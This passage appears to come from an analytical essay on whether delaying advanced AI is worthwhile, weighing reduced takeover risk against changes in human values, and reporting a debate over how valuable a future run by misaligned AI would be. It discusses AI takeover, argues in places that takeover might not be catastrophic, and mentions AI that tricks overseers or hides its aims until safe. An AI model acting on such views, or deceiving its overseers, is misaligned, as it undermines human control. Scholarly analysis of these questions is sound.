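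Tomasik has since partly withdrawn his conclusion, but not the arithmetic. If everyone promotes their own values at the expense of shared goals, they may all end up worse off than if they had compromised. He also has mixed feelings about reducing extinction risk, because he thinks space colonisation could create astronomical amounts of suffering.

### Proportional losses and fixed losses

The break-even formula assumes that worse values reduce the value of every part of the future by the same proportion. Ord calls such a change a diminution, and its opposite an enhancement. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he multiplies the value of the future by a factor γᵥ for an enhancement or diminution, and by a factor γₚ for a change in the chance of survival. On its own, the first kind of change alters the value of the future by (γᵥ − 1)V and the second by (γₚ − 1)V, where V is the value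 of the whole future. An enhancement is therefore better than a reduction in existential risk if its factor is larger.

In Ord's example, an action raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent, so γₚ is 81/80, or 1.0125. If a delay did this, a change in values that multiplied the future's value by 80/81, a loss of 1.2 percent, would cancel the gain (second row of the table). The percentage loss is slightly smaller than the 1.25 percent gain because it applies to the larger expected value after the gain.

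But some harms do not grow with civilisation. Ord calls a permanent improvement of fixed size a gain, and a permanent reduction of fixed size a loss. His example of a gain is better lives for animals on Earth, which would not become more valuable as humanity spread to other planets. Suppose that value change during a delay makes every future year worse by a tenth of the value the world now produces in a year. If the average future year is 1,000 times as valuable as the present one, this loss is 0.01 percent of the total. A shift that took a tenth of the value of every future year would reduce the total by 10 percent.

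So the same change in attitudes could be trivial or enormous, depending on whether its effects stay local. A lasting indifference to farmed animals might count as a fixed loss if it only ever affects farms on Earth, but it is much closer to a diminution if it shapes how a spacefaring civilisation treats digital minds.

Ord warns that many apparent enhancements would have happened later anyway. Reductions in existential risk are less prone to this problem, because an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition. The same warning applies to diminutions, so λ excludes changes that would have happened without a delay.

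His framework also shows why the break-even formula can leave out lost time. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, a delay with no other effects loses value equal to its length multiplied by the difference between the yearly value at the end and the yearly value now. For a civilisation that lasts a million years and spends most of them at a high plateau, a ten-year delay loses about one part in 100,000 of the total value. Including this loss would lower a break-even shift of 11.1 percent by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

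### When a safer future is a worse one

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe a choice with the same structure as the decision about delay. In their example, terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times.

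They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks the baseline without it. The first part is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. For the world government, these impacts are 0.01 and −0.05, a net loss of 4 percent of the future's value.

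MacAskill and Assadi do not solve for the point where the two parts cancel, but when a delay is compared with no delay, that point is λ*. Their world government would break even at a shift of 1 percent, but the actual shift is 5 percent. It would be the better choice only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 percent.

They argue against Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, which tells altruists to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who followed Maxipok strictly would choose the world government, and would approve of any delay that reduced existential risk. But Bostrom proposed it only as a rule of thumb, so it can still be useful despite an invented counterexample if such cases are rare.

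How rare they are depends partly on whether futures fall into two groups, one very good and one nearly worthless, with little in between. If they do, a shift in values that leaves humanity in the good group loses almost no value, so λ is close to zero unless the shift moves humanity into the nearly worthless group. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid arguments that might change his mind.

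Futures might also fall into two categories if the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all others. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but point out that different groups might divide up space, with only some using their share in the best way. The value of the future could then lie anywhere between the two extremes. If a delay reduced the share controlled by the groups with the best values from 30 percent to 27 percent, λ would be about 10 percent, a partial loss that would not normally be called an existential catastrophe.

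Even a strict follower of Maxipok has to take some value change into account. Bostrom counts a permanent global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe. In the break-even formula, "AI catastrophe" covers only extinction and AI takeover, so the loss from a permanent human dictatorship belongs in λ. A delay that made AI takeover less likely could therefore still raise the overall risk of existential catastrophe, by making such a dictatorship more likely.

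### What the formula leaves out

The government in the model decides once and cannot revise the decision. A real government could start with a short delay, watch what happened to safety research and politics, and then extend the delay or end it. This flexibility makes a short delay look better than the formula implies, provided the government would end it if values began to deteriorate.

The formula also uses the same u with and without the delay, but people might use the time to make a takeover less bad. MacAskill and Trammell suggest choosing the goals given to AI so that even a system that escaped human control would produce a good future. If a delay halved a 20 percent risk and also raised u from 0 to 0.05, the break-even shift would increase only from 11.1 percent to 11.7 percent, because u only matters in the 10 percent of cases where a takeover still happens.

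The calculation also omits outside risk, the yearly chance that a war, a pandemic or something else ruins the future during the delay. Including it would lower the break-even shift.

Assuming that risk and values are independent can make a much larger difference. A world that comes close to an AI catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways, so the futures that a delay saves may be worse than average. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent and F is 19 percent. If it is badly run, the risk is 38 percent and F is 1 percent. The average risk is 20 percent and the average F is 10 percent, as in their main example.

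Now suppose an intervention prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. There is a 95 percent chance that the world is badly run, because 38 of every 40 catastrophes occur in badly run worlds. The expected F of the saved future is therefore 1.9 percent, about a fifth of the average.

This has a large effect on the break-even shift. Suppose a delay halves the risk in both kinds of world, to 1 percent and 19 percent. Average risk falls from 20 percent to 10 percent, as in the first row of the table. But the expected value of the future, before any value change, rises only from 0.0962 to 0.0981. A shift that removed 1.9 percent of the future's value in both kinds of world would cancel the benefit, compared with 11.1 percent if risk and values were independent.

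The correlation could also run the other way. If computing power can be used far more efficiently than it is today, AI may advance faster and be more likely to take over. But a civilisation that kept control could also create more value with the same computers, so the futures saved from takeover would be better than average. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument weaker than the one about badly run worlds, though they admit this is debatable.

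## How much a future under misaligned AI would be worth

Most of the break-even shifts so far assume that an AI takeover leaves nothing of value. If a future run by misaligned AI would be worth something, preventing a takeover gains less, and a smaller change in human values would cancel the gain. The break-even formula includes this effect through the factor 1 − u, where u is the value of such a future relative to one under human control. The table shows the break-even shift for two delays that start from a 20 percent risk of takeover.

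| u | Break-even shift if delay cuts the risk by 10 points | Break-even shift if delay cuts the risk by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16.7 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 0 | 11.1 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 0.1 | 10.0 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 0.3 | 7.8 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 0.5 | 5.6 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 0.9 | 1.1 percent | 0.1 percent |

If u is 1, the break-even shift is zero, and any expected loss from value change is enough reason not to delay. If u is above 1, the AI future is better, and lowering the risk of takeover does harm.

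The formula can also compare the two kinds of damage directly. A delay that cuts the risk of takeover from 20 percent to 10 percent is worthwhile if the value change it brings would do less than one-ninth as much damage as a takeover. If the delay cuts the risk only to 19 percent, the threshold falls to one eighty-first. Someone who can't say how bad either outcome would be may still have a view about how they compare.

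A takeover could have a low u even if humans survived it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. For a longtermist, what the AI does with the rest of the universe matters far more than how many people survive. In the comments on Barnett (2023), *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (EA stands for effective altruism), Ryan Greenblatt says that a trillionth of future resources would easily be enough to let everyone live as long as they want and to keep human civilisation going. An AI could leave humanity that much and waste the rest.

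### The replacement argument

Matthew Barnett thinks it is plausible that, on an impartial view, an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one. He argued for this in 2025 and again in 2026, using four main premises.

1. Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* gives extinction overwhelming weight because an event like an asteroid strike could leave nobody to settle the universe.
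2. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would still be there afterwards, and would probably build a civilisation and spread through space.
3. An impartial view gives equal weight to the interests of all beings that have experiences or preferences, whatever their species and whether they are biological or digital.
4. Nobody has produced good evidence that an AI civilisation would contain less of value than a human one.

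Barnett concludes that a takeover would be a disaster for the roughly eight billion people alive at the time, but not an astronomical one, and that it should therefore be weighed against the lives AI could save and improve, which are on the same scale.

Barnett compares an AI takeover to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. Everyone now alive will die of old age unless medicine improves enormously, and the people who replace them will have other values. He doubts that replacement by AI would be much worse. He suspects that many people who disagree care about the human species as a category, in addition to its individual members, which utilitarianism gives them no reason to do. He grants that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay, for instance by arguing that AI would not be conscious or would cause immense suffering, but he complains that people rarely support these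 claims with evidence.

Most longtermists could accept the first three premises, so the dispute is mainly about the fourth. Barnett says we should suspend judgment because an AI civilisation could be much better or much worse than a human one. But to decide about delay we need an expected value for u, and uncertainty doesn't make that value 1. Someone who thinks an AI future is equally likely to be worthless or as good as a human one should set u at 0.5, which halves the break-even shift. A small chance of a much better future could raise u again. For example, a 5 percent chance that the AI future is worth 20 times as much as the human one adds 1 to u.

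### Consciousness and the use of resources

One reply to Barnett is that the AI systems might not be conscious. Bostrom has described a future full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them as "a Disneyland without children".

Barnett thinks sophisticated AI will probably be conscious, partly because consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with us was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. In addition, most theories of consciousness concern how a mind processes information and don't require it to be biological.

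One of Barnett's critics replies that evolution faced a constraint that AI developers don't. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to make this possible. In standard AI training, a separate procedure adjusts the network, which never receives its own score as an input. The critic gives this account about a 20 percent chance of being roughly right, and calls the number very made-up.

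Knowing whether AI can be conscious would not be enough to determine u, because a future under human control would probably be full of AI systems too. Barnett expects that whether these systems were conscious would depend largely on economic efficiency in both futures. If so, doubts about machine consciousness reduce the value of both. They reduce u only if humans would be more likely than misaligned AI to create conscious beings on purpose.

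Greenblatt thinks that what beings create on purpose matters most. A computer designed to run wonderful lives could contain far more value than one that runs a factory and happens to be conscious. Nearly all the value of the future would then come from whoever was trying to create it. For example, if humans would spend 20 percent of their resources on creating value and a misaligned AI would spend 2 percent, u would be about 0.1, even if the AI's workers were quite happy. He expects thoughtful people to converge on something like his own values after reflection, and AI to do so much less.

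Barnett doubts that humans would do so well. Few people are total utilitarians, and humans create other conscious animals mostly to use them, above all for meat. Many people want to keep wild habitats natural, even though a utilitarian might favour intervening to help the animals in them. Barnett expects people to use aligned AI mainly to increase their own consumption. An AI that learned from human writing would pick up human moral concepts, perhaps without all the intuitions that make humans bad utilitarians. Even an AI with a seemingly pointless goal might get real satisfaction from achieving it, as a person might from owning a luxury watch.

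Greenblatt replies to the last point that selfish beings have little reason to create others. Ten billion people spending their wealth on themselves would produce happiness very inefficiently, and so would a few AI systems doing the same. This makes u hard to estimate, because selfishness reduces the value of both futures. Greenblatt thinks these reductions largely cancel out, and that the comparison depends on how much altruism remains in each future.

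A misaligned AI could cause suffering as well as waste resources. Pain helps animals learn what to avoid, and an AI with no objection to suffering might make its workers able to feel pain if that was useful. Some people who give special weight to preventing suffering therefore think u may be negative. If u is negative, a takeover is worse than an extinction that leaves nobody behind, and the break-even shift is larger than in the standard case.

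### Shared pointers to value

The values of human descendants will also differ from ours, so Barnett's critics have to explain why AI successors would be worse. Their main answer is that human generations share genes and culture, which lead to values like ours much more reliably than AI training does. If we can't specify exactly what we care about, people who resemble us are a better guide to it than any other successor.

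One critic illustrates this with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible value systems that use human moral concepts, and that humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. If an aligned AI gives those thousand equal weight, yours gets one part in a thousand. A misaligned AI has values drawn at random from the same million, so the expected weight on yours is one part in a million. If you consider everything else worthless, u is 0.001.

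However, this result assumes that other value systems are worthless to you. Suppose instead that resources spent on any of them are worth a tenth as much to you as resources spent on your own. The human future then scores about 0.1009 and the AI future about 0.1000, so u is 0.99. You now lose almost nothing from a takeover, even though AI is still just as unlikely to share your exact values.

So the toy model supports a low u only if value is fragile, that is, if a future aimed at slightly wrong goals would be nearly worthless. Yudkowsky has defended this view for many years. But if value is fragile, λ can be large too, as it can under a fussy moral view. In support, Barnett notes that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural movement 500 or 1,000 years ago. A utilitarian who fears a random draw from the space of possible values should also worry about what the next few centuries of human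 culture will produce.

The critic accepts that generational change is a worry, but a smaller one than misaligned AI, because future humans' values will correlate more strongly with ours than an AI's values will. This seems right for a delay of ten years, since most adults alive at the end will have been adults at the start, but it is less obvious for a delay of several centuries. If a delay halves a 20 percent risk of takeover, the critic's case for it requires human value change to do less than one-ninth as much damage as a takeover would.

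### Which AIs would be good successors

In his 2018 essay *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to work out when it would be acceptable to hand the future to an unaligned AI. The essay came up in Greenblatt's exchange with Barnett, and each thought it supported his own position.

Christiano thinks many people are happy to be succeeded by AI because they imagine it as a kind of child. He thinks comparing AI to a corporation is equally accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some strange goal derived from profit, long after the original purpose had disappeared. This could turn out to be valuable, but that is far from obvious.

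He separates whether an AI's experiences matter from whether it would be a good successor, and thinks that what the AI wants is much more important than what it feels. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still fill the galaxy with things that have no value. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on the essay, adds the question of whether a successor civilisation would need to contain billions of beings that we would recognise as individuals.

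To show that an unaligned AI could be a good successor, Christiano imagines a simulation of Earth in which evolution runs until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. The simulation's creators then tell its inhabitants about the real world and hand them control of it. Nobody has given these beings our values, but they have a history much like ours. If we lived in such a simulation, we might hope that its creators would trust us. By the golden rule, we should consider trusting the beings in our own simulation.

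The developers could protect themselves by releasing only a civilisation that would show the same generosity to others. They would also have to check whom the simulated people would trust, because a civilisation willing to hand its world to anyone would be a poor choice. Readers of the essay disagreed about whether developers could predict such decisions without simulating a long chain of civilisations, each judging the next.

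Christiano would still strongly prefer aligned AI because people who remain in control can think for longer and hand over power later if they find a successor they trust. If humans would eventually recognise a better successor and step aside, the human future already includes most of the value of the AI one, so u can't be far above 1. Barnett replies that having such options is valuable only if people choose well, and he doesn't expect humanity to choose especially well by utilitarian standards.

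### Greenblatt's estimate

In December 2023, Greenblatt told Barnett that AI systems that took over would probably achieve 10 to 30 percent of the value of a future under human control. At these values, the break-even shift for a delay that halves a 20 percent risk is 10.0 to 7.8 percent, compared with 11.1 percent if a takeover leaves nothing of value.

Greenblatt would be reasonably happy to give the universe to aliens, who he expects would achieve 50 to 90 percent of the value. He would also be fairly happy to give it to dogs if a careful process had raised their intelligence to the human level. He thinks aliens and dogs are in roughly the same position as humans, so we should be willing to swap places with them. His estimate for misaligned AI therefore does not reflect a general distrust of non-human minds.

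Greenblatt trusts AI less because of how developers train it. He asks Barnett to imagine a system that has spent the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality web text. Developers then select it for getting results, which in some cases means selecting it for tricking its human overseers. Greenblatt says this is somewhat worse than what he expects. His estimate also applies only to AI that has succeeded in taking over. Since its makers presumably did not want this, the takeover is evidence that they failed to give it the values they intended.

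Barnett finds it bizarre to trust aliens more than AI, since aliens would have learned nothing from us, while AI systems learn from human data. He also doesn't think a takeover would be strong evidence that an AI has bad values, because humans lie about their motives too, and many would behave differently as dictators than they now say they would.

*human takeover might be worse than ai takeover* makes a similar argument, comparing AI takeover with one person using AI to seize the world. Current models are nicer, more patient and more honest than most people, and evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty. A human-level AI might therefore meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human. But the essay concedes that future systems will get more training aimed at economic output, which could make them less nice. If Greenblatt is right about what a takeover reveals,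 current models' good behaviour is also weak evidence about the kind of AI that would take over.

Greenblatt's range is best treated as one informed guess. He said he had spent about one working day on the question, and guessed that the people whose judgment he would trust had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it. He also said that learning more about AI could make him feel much better about a takeover.

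### How good the human future would be

Since u is a fraction, it can be high either because the AI future is good or because the human future is poor. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) suggests that the human future may be very poor.

The essay compares three kinds of future. In an optimal world, people or AI systems use resources according to the right values. In a compromise world, they follow a bargain among reasonable moral theories. In an unguided world, they follow no moral plan, and Bentham's Bulldog expects this outcome if humans stay in charge. He guesses that a compromise world would have less than 10 percent of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10 percent of the value of a compromise one. By these guesses, the default human future would have less than 1 percent of the value of an optimal one.

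A misaligned AI wouldn't need to do well to match such a low benchmark. If the human future is worth 1 percent of the best one, a 2 percent chance that the AI future is worth half as much as the best one is enough to bring u to 1. But a future shaped by an AI with worthless goals would still have a value close to zero.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes handing most important decisions to AI systems that have passed tests for alignment and philosophical ability and are willing to change their minds. The essay does not recommend letting misaligned AI take over, and it warns against amoral AI systems that maximise profit. If people followed this advice, a human-controlled future could become near-optimal after the handoff, and u would fall sharply. The value of a takeover therefore depends partly on what humans would have done with aligned AI.

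### Barnett's four figures

On 24 December 2023, after Greenblatt asked him to be more quantitative, Barnett gave rough values for four possible futures. His estimates include both value change and the risk of misalignment, which few published estimates do. He added that he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers.

| | AI built tomorrow | AI built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 percent | 50 percent |
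| Unaligned | 15 percent | 25 percent |

Barnett did not work out what these figures imply about delay, but the calculation is short. Let a be the chance that AI built now would be aligned, and b the chance that AI built after a century would be. Building it now is worth

a + 0.15(1 − a) = 0.15 + 0.85a

and waiting a century is worth

0.5b + 0.25(1 − b) = 0.25 + 0.25b

Waiting is better if b, the chance of alignment after a century's delay, is greater than 3.4a − 0.4, where a is the chance now. If the chance now is 20 percent, the later chance has to exceed 28 percent. If it is 30 percent now, the later chance has to exceed 62 percent. Above about 41 percent, no improvement is enough, because even certain alignment in a century would be worth only 50 percent.

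Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 25 percent. If the other 75 percent counts as alignment, building AI now is worth 79 percent on Barnett's figures, and a century's delay could never be worth as much. On the same figures, someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would prefer to wait. If the chance of alignment now is below about 17 percent, a century's delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve that chance, because Barnett values unaligned AI more highly if it comes later.

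He doesn't explain why that value rises from 15 to 25 percent. In his figures, the difference between aligned and unaligned AI shrinks from 85 points to 25 over the century, and u rises from 0.15 to 0.5. These changes are easier to understand if much of the harm of a takeover falls on people alive today, because nearly all of them will be dead in a hundred years anyway, unless some other technology has greatly extended their lives.

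This also explains why Barnett values unaligned AI at only 15 percent even though he thinks AI successors might be as good as human ones. He is impartial about future beings but partial to his family, his friends and other people now alive. The four figures reflect his whole view, while the replacement argument concerns just the impartial part.

For the same reason, the fall from 100 to 50 percent is not an estimate of λ. When a commenter called frib asked what caused such a huge drop, Barnett said he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people who exist now, our communities and relationships, our present values, and sentient life having good experiences. He said much of this will be gone in a hundred years. Only the loss of present values clearly belongs in λ, and Barnett did not say how much of the drop it accounts for.

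Frib thought that a simple utilitarian calculation would put the second figure very close to 100 percent, and asked whether Barnett had included the risk of extinction during the century. On an impartial view, new people and communities can replace the old ones without any loss. If outside risk is also left out, any remaining gap between the figure and 100 percent is λ. The table below compares the chance of alignment that a century's delay would need to achieve under Barnett's figure and under an impartial figure of exactly 100 percent, with his other three figures unchanged.

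| Chance of alignment now (a) | Chance needed after a century, if aligned AI is then worth 50 percent | Chance needed after a century, if aligned AI is then worth 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 28 percent | 9 percent |
| 30 percent | 62 percent | 21 percent |
| 40 percent | 96 percent | 32 percent |
| 80 percent | Impossible | 77 percent |

In the last column, waiting is worthwhile even if it makes alignment slightly less likely, again because of the higher value for unaligned AI in a century. If that value stayed at 15 percent, the delay would be worthwhile whenever it improved the chance of alignment at all. So whether a long delay is worthwhile depends much more on Barnett's second figure than on his two estimates for unaligned AI.

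A century is also far longer than most proposed delays. If the value of aligned AI halved at a steady rate over a hundred years, it would fall by about 0.7 percent a year, or 6.7 percent over a decade. If the value of unaligned AI also rose steadily, a ten-year delay would have to reduce a 20 percent risk by about 6.7 points to be worthwhile. On these assumptions, a ten-year delay that halved the risk would be worthwhile even with Barnett's figures, though he doubts that delay would reduce it by nearly that much.

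## When another year of delay stops being worth it

A government that can reconsider a delay every year needs a rule for when to end it. The rule has to weigh the safety gained from another year against what the world would lose in the meantime.

### The stopping rule

Suppose a takeover leaves nothing of value, so u is 0, and let p(t) be the chance of an AI catastrophe if advanced AI arrives after t years of delay. Waiting has two costs. One is outside risk, h. The other is value change, which permanently removes a share v of the future's value each year. If h and v stay constant, a delay of t years has an expected value of

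V(t) = (1 − p(t)) × e^(−(h + v)t)

Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. Differentiating shows that V keeps rising as long as

(yearly fall in p) / (1 − p) > h + v

When the two sides become equal, it is time to stop waiting.

The left side is the proportional increase in the chance of avoiding catastrophe. A year of delay that cuts the risk from 20 to 19 percent is worthwhile only if the combined loss from outside risk and value change is less than about 1.25 percent. For a cut from 50 to 49 percent, that threshold rises to about 2 percent.

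*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives this rule counting outside risk as the only harm from delay. Value change can enter the rule in the same way, because a steady loss of value reduces the expected value of the future just as a steady risk of extinction does. The post also concludes that if outside risk never falls below some minimum, humanity should eventually deploy superintelligence however dangerous it is, since a civilisation that waits forever is certain to be destroyed by something else. Value change supports that conclusion less well because values can drift back, which makes a constant v a fair approximation for a few decades but not for a thousand years.

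### A worked example

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and falls continuously at a rate of a tenth of its current level per year. After ten years it is 7.4 percent, and after twenty it is 2.7 percent. The table shows when to stop delaying for different yearly losses from value change. Without any delay, the future is worth 0.800.

| Combined yearly loss (h + v) | Best delay | Risk at that point | Expected value |
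|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 30 years | 1.0 percent | 0.961 |
| 0.5 percent | 14 years | 4.8 percent | 0.886 |
| 2 percent | 2 years | 16.7 percent | 0.803 |
| Above 2.5 percent | None | 20 percent | 0.800 |

The limit of 2.5 percent comes from the start of the delay, when the risk is falling by two percentage points a year and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80 percent. The risk falls more slowly after that, so if waiting isn't worthwhile at the start, it won't be worthwhile later.

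The forum post uses the same rate of decline with an outside risk of 0.1 percent a year, as in the first row. Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A government that cares mainly about its own survival should accept even more risk. If it thought it had a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it would deploy at a risk of about 9 percent. A new safety technique might therefore backfire by lowering the risk just enough to persuade such a government to deploy, while leaving it far above the level humanity should accept.

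Stopping a few years before or after the best time makes surprisingly little difference. At a combined loss of 0.5 percent, stopping after 10 or 20 years instead of 14 still gives a value of about 0.88. Two-thirds of the total gain comes from the first five years.

Another year of delay is worth it as long as it lowers the AI risk by more than it adds to the risk from everything else. This depends on how fast the two risks are changing, which is easy to confuse with how large they are. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that as a delay goes on, the risk from AI falls and the risk from everything else rises until they "meet in the middle", after which the world has waited too long. In the first row of the table, the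 AI risk and the accumulated outside risk meet after about 22 years, at 2.2 percent each. But at that point another year still lowers the AI risk by about 0.2 points and adds only 0.1 points of outside risk, so waiting is worth it for another eight years.

The rule can also fail in the opposite direction, because it counts only the next year's gains and losses. Suppose that five years of groundwork produce no visible results and then halve a 20 percent risk all at once. At a combined loss of 0.5 percent a year, the whole delay raises the value of the future from 0.80 to 0.88, but a government that applied the rule after one year would end the delay.

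Some readers of *AI 2040* defend very long delays on these grounds. One wants to wait more than 25 years so that people can first use biotechnology to make humanity more intelligent. One of the scenario's authors replied that doing this for the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and that a smaller group of enhanced people might simply build superintelligence faster. At a combined loss of 0.5 percent a year, waiting 25 years would lose about 12 percent of the future's value. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the wait would be worthwhile only if it brought the risk below about 9 percent.

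Value change will not happen at a steady rate. Much of it may come at once, when an election or a coup replaces the people in charge. A government that expected a worse successor would have reason to end a delay before leaving office, even if catastrophic risk was still falling quickly. If it expected a better successor, it would have reason to prolong the delay.

### The rates people have stated

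Several people have said how much risk reduction they would want in return for a year of delay. Greenblatt suggested a figure in the exchange with Barnett where he also estimated the value of a future under misaligned AI. He thought strong longtermists should wait until another year lowers the risk by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points, which he calls the go-ahead point. This figure accounts for gradual shifts in power, with China as his example, and for outside catastrophes and disruptions such as a nuclear war, after which the survivors might build AI much less carefully. It is therefore one of the few published rates that include any value change, though he doesn't say how much of the figure is due to it.

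Barnett first thought Greenblatt meant that the total risk should fall to 0.1 percent or less, a requirement Barnett would find intolerable. Greenblatt explained that the remaining risk would probably be much higher than the go-ahead point, perhaps more than ten times as high. In the worked example, it is almost exactly ten times as high because the risk falls by a tenth each year. Barnett thought this more reasonable but would still set the go-ahead point higher.

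Greenblatt gave two more figures in May 2025, in the comments on *Winning the power to lose* (Grace, 2025), which argues that people who disagree about AI risk mostly want the same outcome. He would accept about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk to avoid a year of delay, taking everything into account, but only 0.002 points if human deaths were the only harm from waiting. About 0.7 percent of the world's population dies each year, so the second figure implies that an existential catastrophe is about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

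Nearly all of the 0.1 therefore comes from possible shocks. Greenblatt assumed that at least the United States was already taking strong action against misalignment. He estimated a chance of around 1 percent a year of a shock that would lead to AI being developed under worse governance. If such a shock added ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the possibility of one would raise the expected risk by 0.1 points a year. This added risk also slows the fall in p, so anyone who uses his figure for h + v has to leave it out of p to avoid counting it twice.

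Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, thought society would accept only about 0.01 percentage points of risk. He would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly took a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner. Greenblatt pointed out that governments already seem to accept large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce by making some sacrifices. Habryka then agreed that 0.1 made sense if it included outside shocks, which his own figure did not.

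Someone who counts only people now alive would require a much larger reduction in risk for each year of delay. Another commenter, Logan Riggs, rounds annual mortality up to 1 percent and so wants risk to fall by one percentage point per year. He notes that a parent who cared mostly about young children would accept 0.1 points or even 0.02, since young children are unlikely to die during the delay.

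The next table applies the stated rates to the worked example, treating each one as the combined yearly loss.

| Source of the rate | Points per year | What it counts | Best delay in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, deaths only | 0.002 | Deaths during the delay | 69 years |
| Habryka, for society | 0.01 | A year without AI's benefits | 53 years |
| Greenblatt, go-ahead point for longtermists | 0.01 to 0.1 | Outside catastrophes, disruption and shifts in power | 53 to 30 years |
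| Greenblatt, all things considered | 0.1 | Deaths and outside shocks | 30 years |
| Current mortality | 0.7 | Deaths, if only people now alive matter | 11 years |
| Riggs | 1 | The same, rounded up | 8 years |

The highest rate is 500 times the lowest, but the best delay at the highest rate is only about one-ninth as long as at the lowest. Even someone indifferent to future generations should wait eight to eleven years if the risk falls as fast as in the example.

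Including value change narrows the differences further. If it adds a loss of 0.2 percent a year to the stated rates, Habryka's 53 years become 23 and Greenblatt's 30 become 19. Their answers then differ by only four years, even though their estimates of the other losses differ tenfold. If the yearly loss from value change is much above 0.1 percent, it matters more than everything the longtermist rates were meant to cover.

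Using mortality as the benchmark simplifies the problem by treating the years people live before AI arrives as worth nothing compared with the years after. Someone who mostly wants a normal lifespan for their family has less to gain from AI and a great deal to lose. Greenblatt guesses that if delay could not reduce the danger at all, ordinary concern for people now alive would favour waiting indefinitely once building AI was expected to kill somewhere between 5 and 20 percent of the population. Bostrom's timing model goes further than the benchmark by counting expected years of life.

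Greenblatt and Barnett also disagree about what rate ordinary people would choose. Greenblatt says about 0.1 points. He starts from the yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25 percent, and roughly halves it because people care especially about children. Barnett thinks the figure is closer to 1 point, since societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, run up public debt and have fewer and fewer children. Greenblatt replied that by this reasoning people hardly care about ageing either, because they spend so little on research to stop it. Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine slows ageing even though it isn't called ageing research, and Greenblatt partly agreed.

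Barnett has also said that a one-year delay that lowered extinction risk by ten percentage points would clearly be worthwhile, but a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point would not. The minimum risk reduction he would accept for each year of delay is therefore somewhere between 0.1 and 10 points, a range that includes both Riggs's figure and current mortality. He rejects the second delay because nearly a billion people would die who might otherwise have been saved. At the current 62 million deaths a year, the number would be closer to 600 million, but the lower figure wouldn't change his conclusion.

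### How much safety a delay would buy

People's stated rates differ less than their estimates of how much a delay would achieve. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years, or even less, could easily halve the risk, because it would massively increase the total amount of safety work. He also thinks a two-year pause, used only in the right conditions, would cut the risk of takeover by around a half or maybe a third.

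Barnett puts the chance that AI will directly cause human extinction within 30 years at roughly 4 percent, and doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce existential risk by more than a tiny amount. Cars, planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because many people used them, which exposed faults that engineers then fixed. He expects AI to become safer in the same way, so he thinks stopping development would mostly interrupt that process.

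Greenblatt's pause would avoid some of this problem because it would stop only the growth of general capabilities. Companies could go on deploying existing systems and learning from their failures. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explains another difficulty with Barnett's comparison. Unlike a faulty lift, a misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide its aims until it no longer had to, in which case ordinary use would not reveal the fault in time.

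Greenblatt and Barnett would disagree about a pause even if they agreed on how well safety research works. Halving the risk in five years means reducing it by about 14 percent of its level each year. At that rate, the first year of delay would be worthwhile at any combined loss below 4.6 percent if the risk of takeover started at the 25 percent Greenblatt has given, but only below 0.6 percent if it started at Barnett's 4 percent. Current mortality is higher than 0.6 percent, so someone who shared Barnett's estimate of the risk and cared only about people now alive would reject the pause even on Greenblatt's view of what it could achieve. If five years removed only a tenth of the 4 percent, the limit would be less than 0.1 percent, and a 0.1 percent loss from value change alone would rule out a delay.

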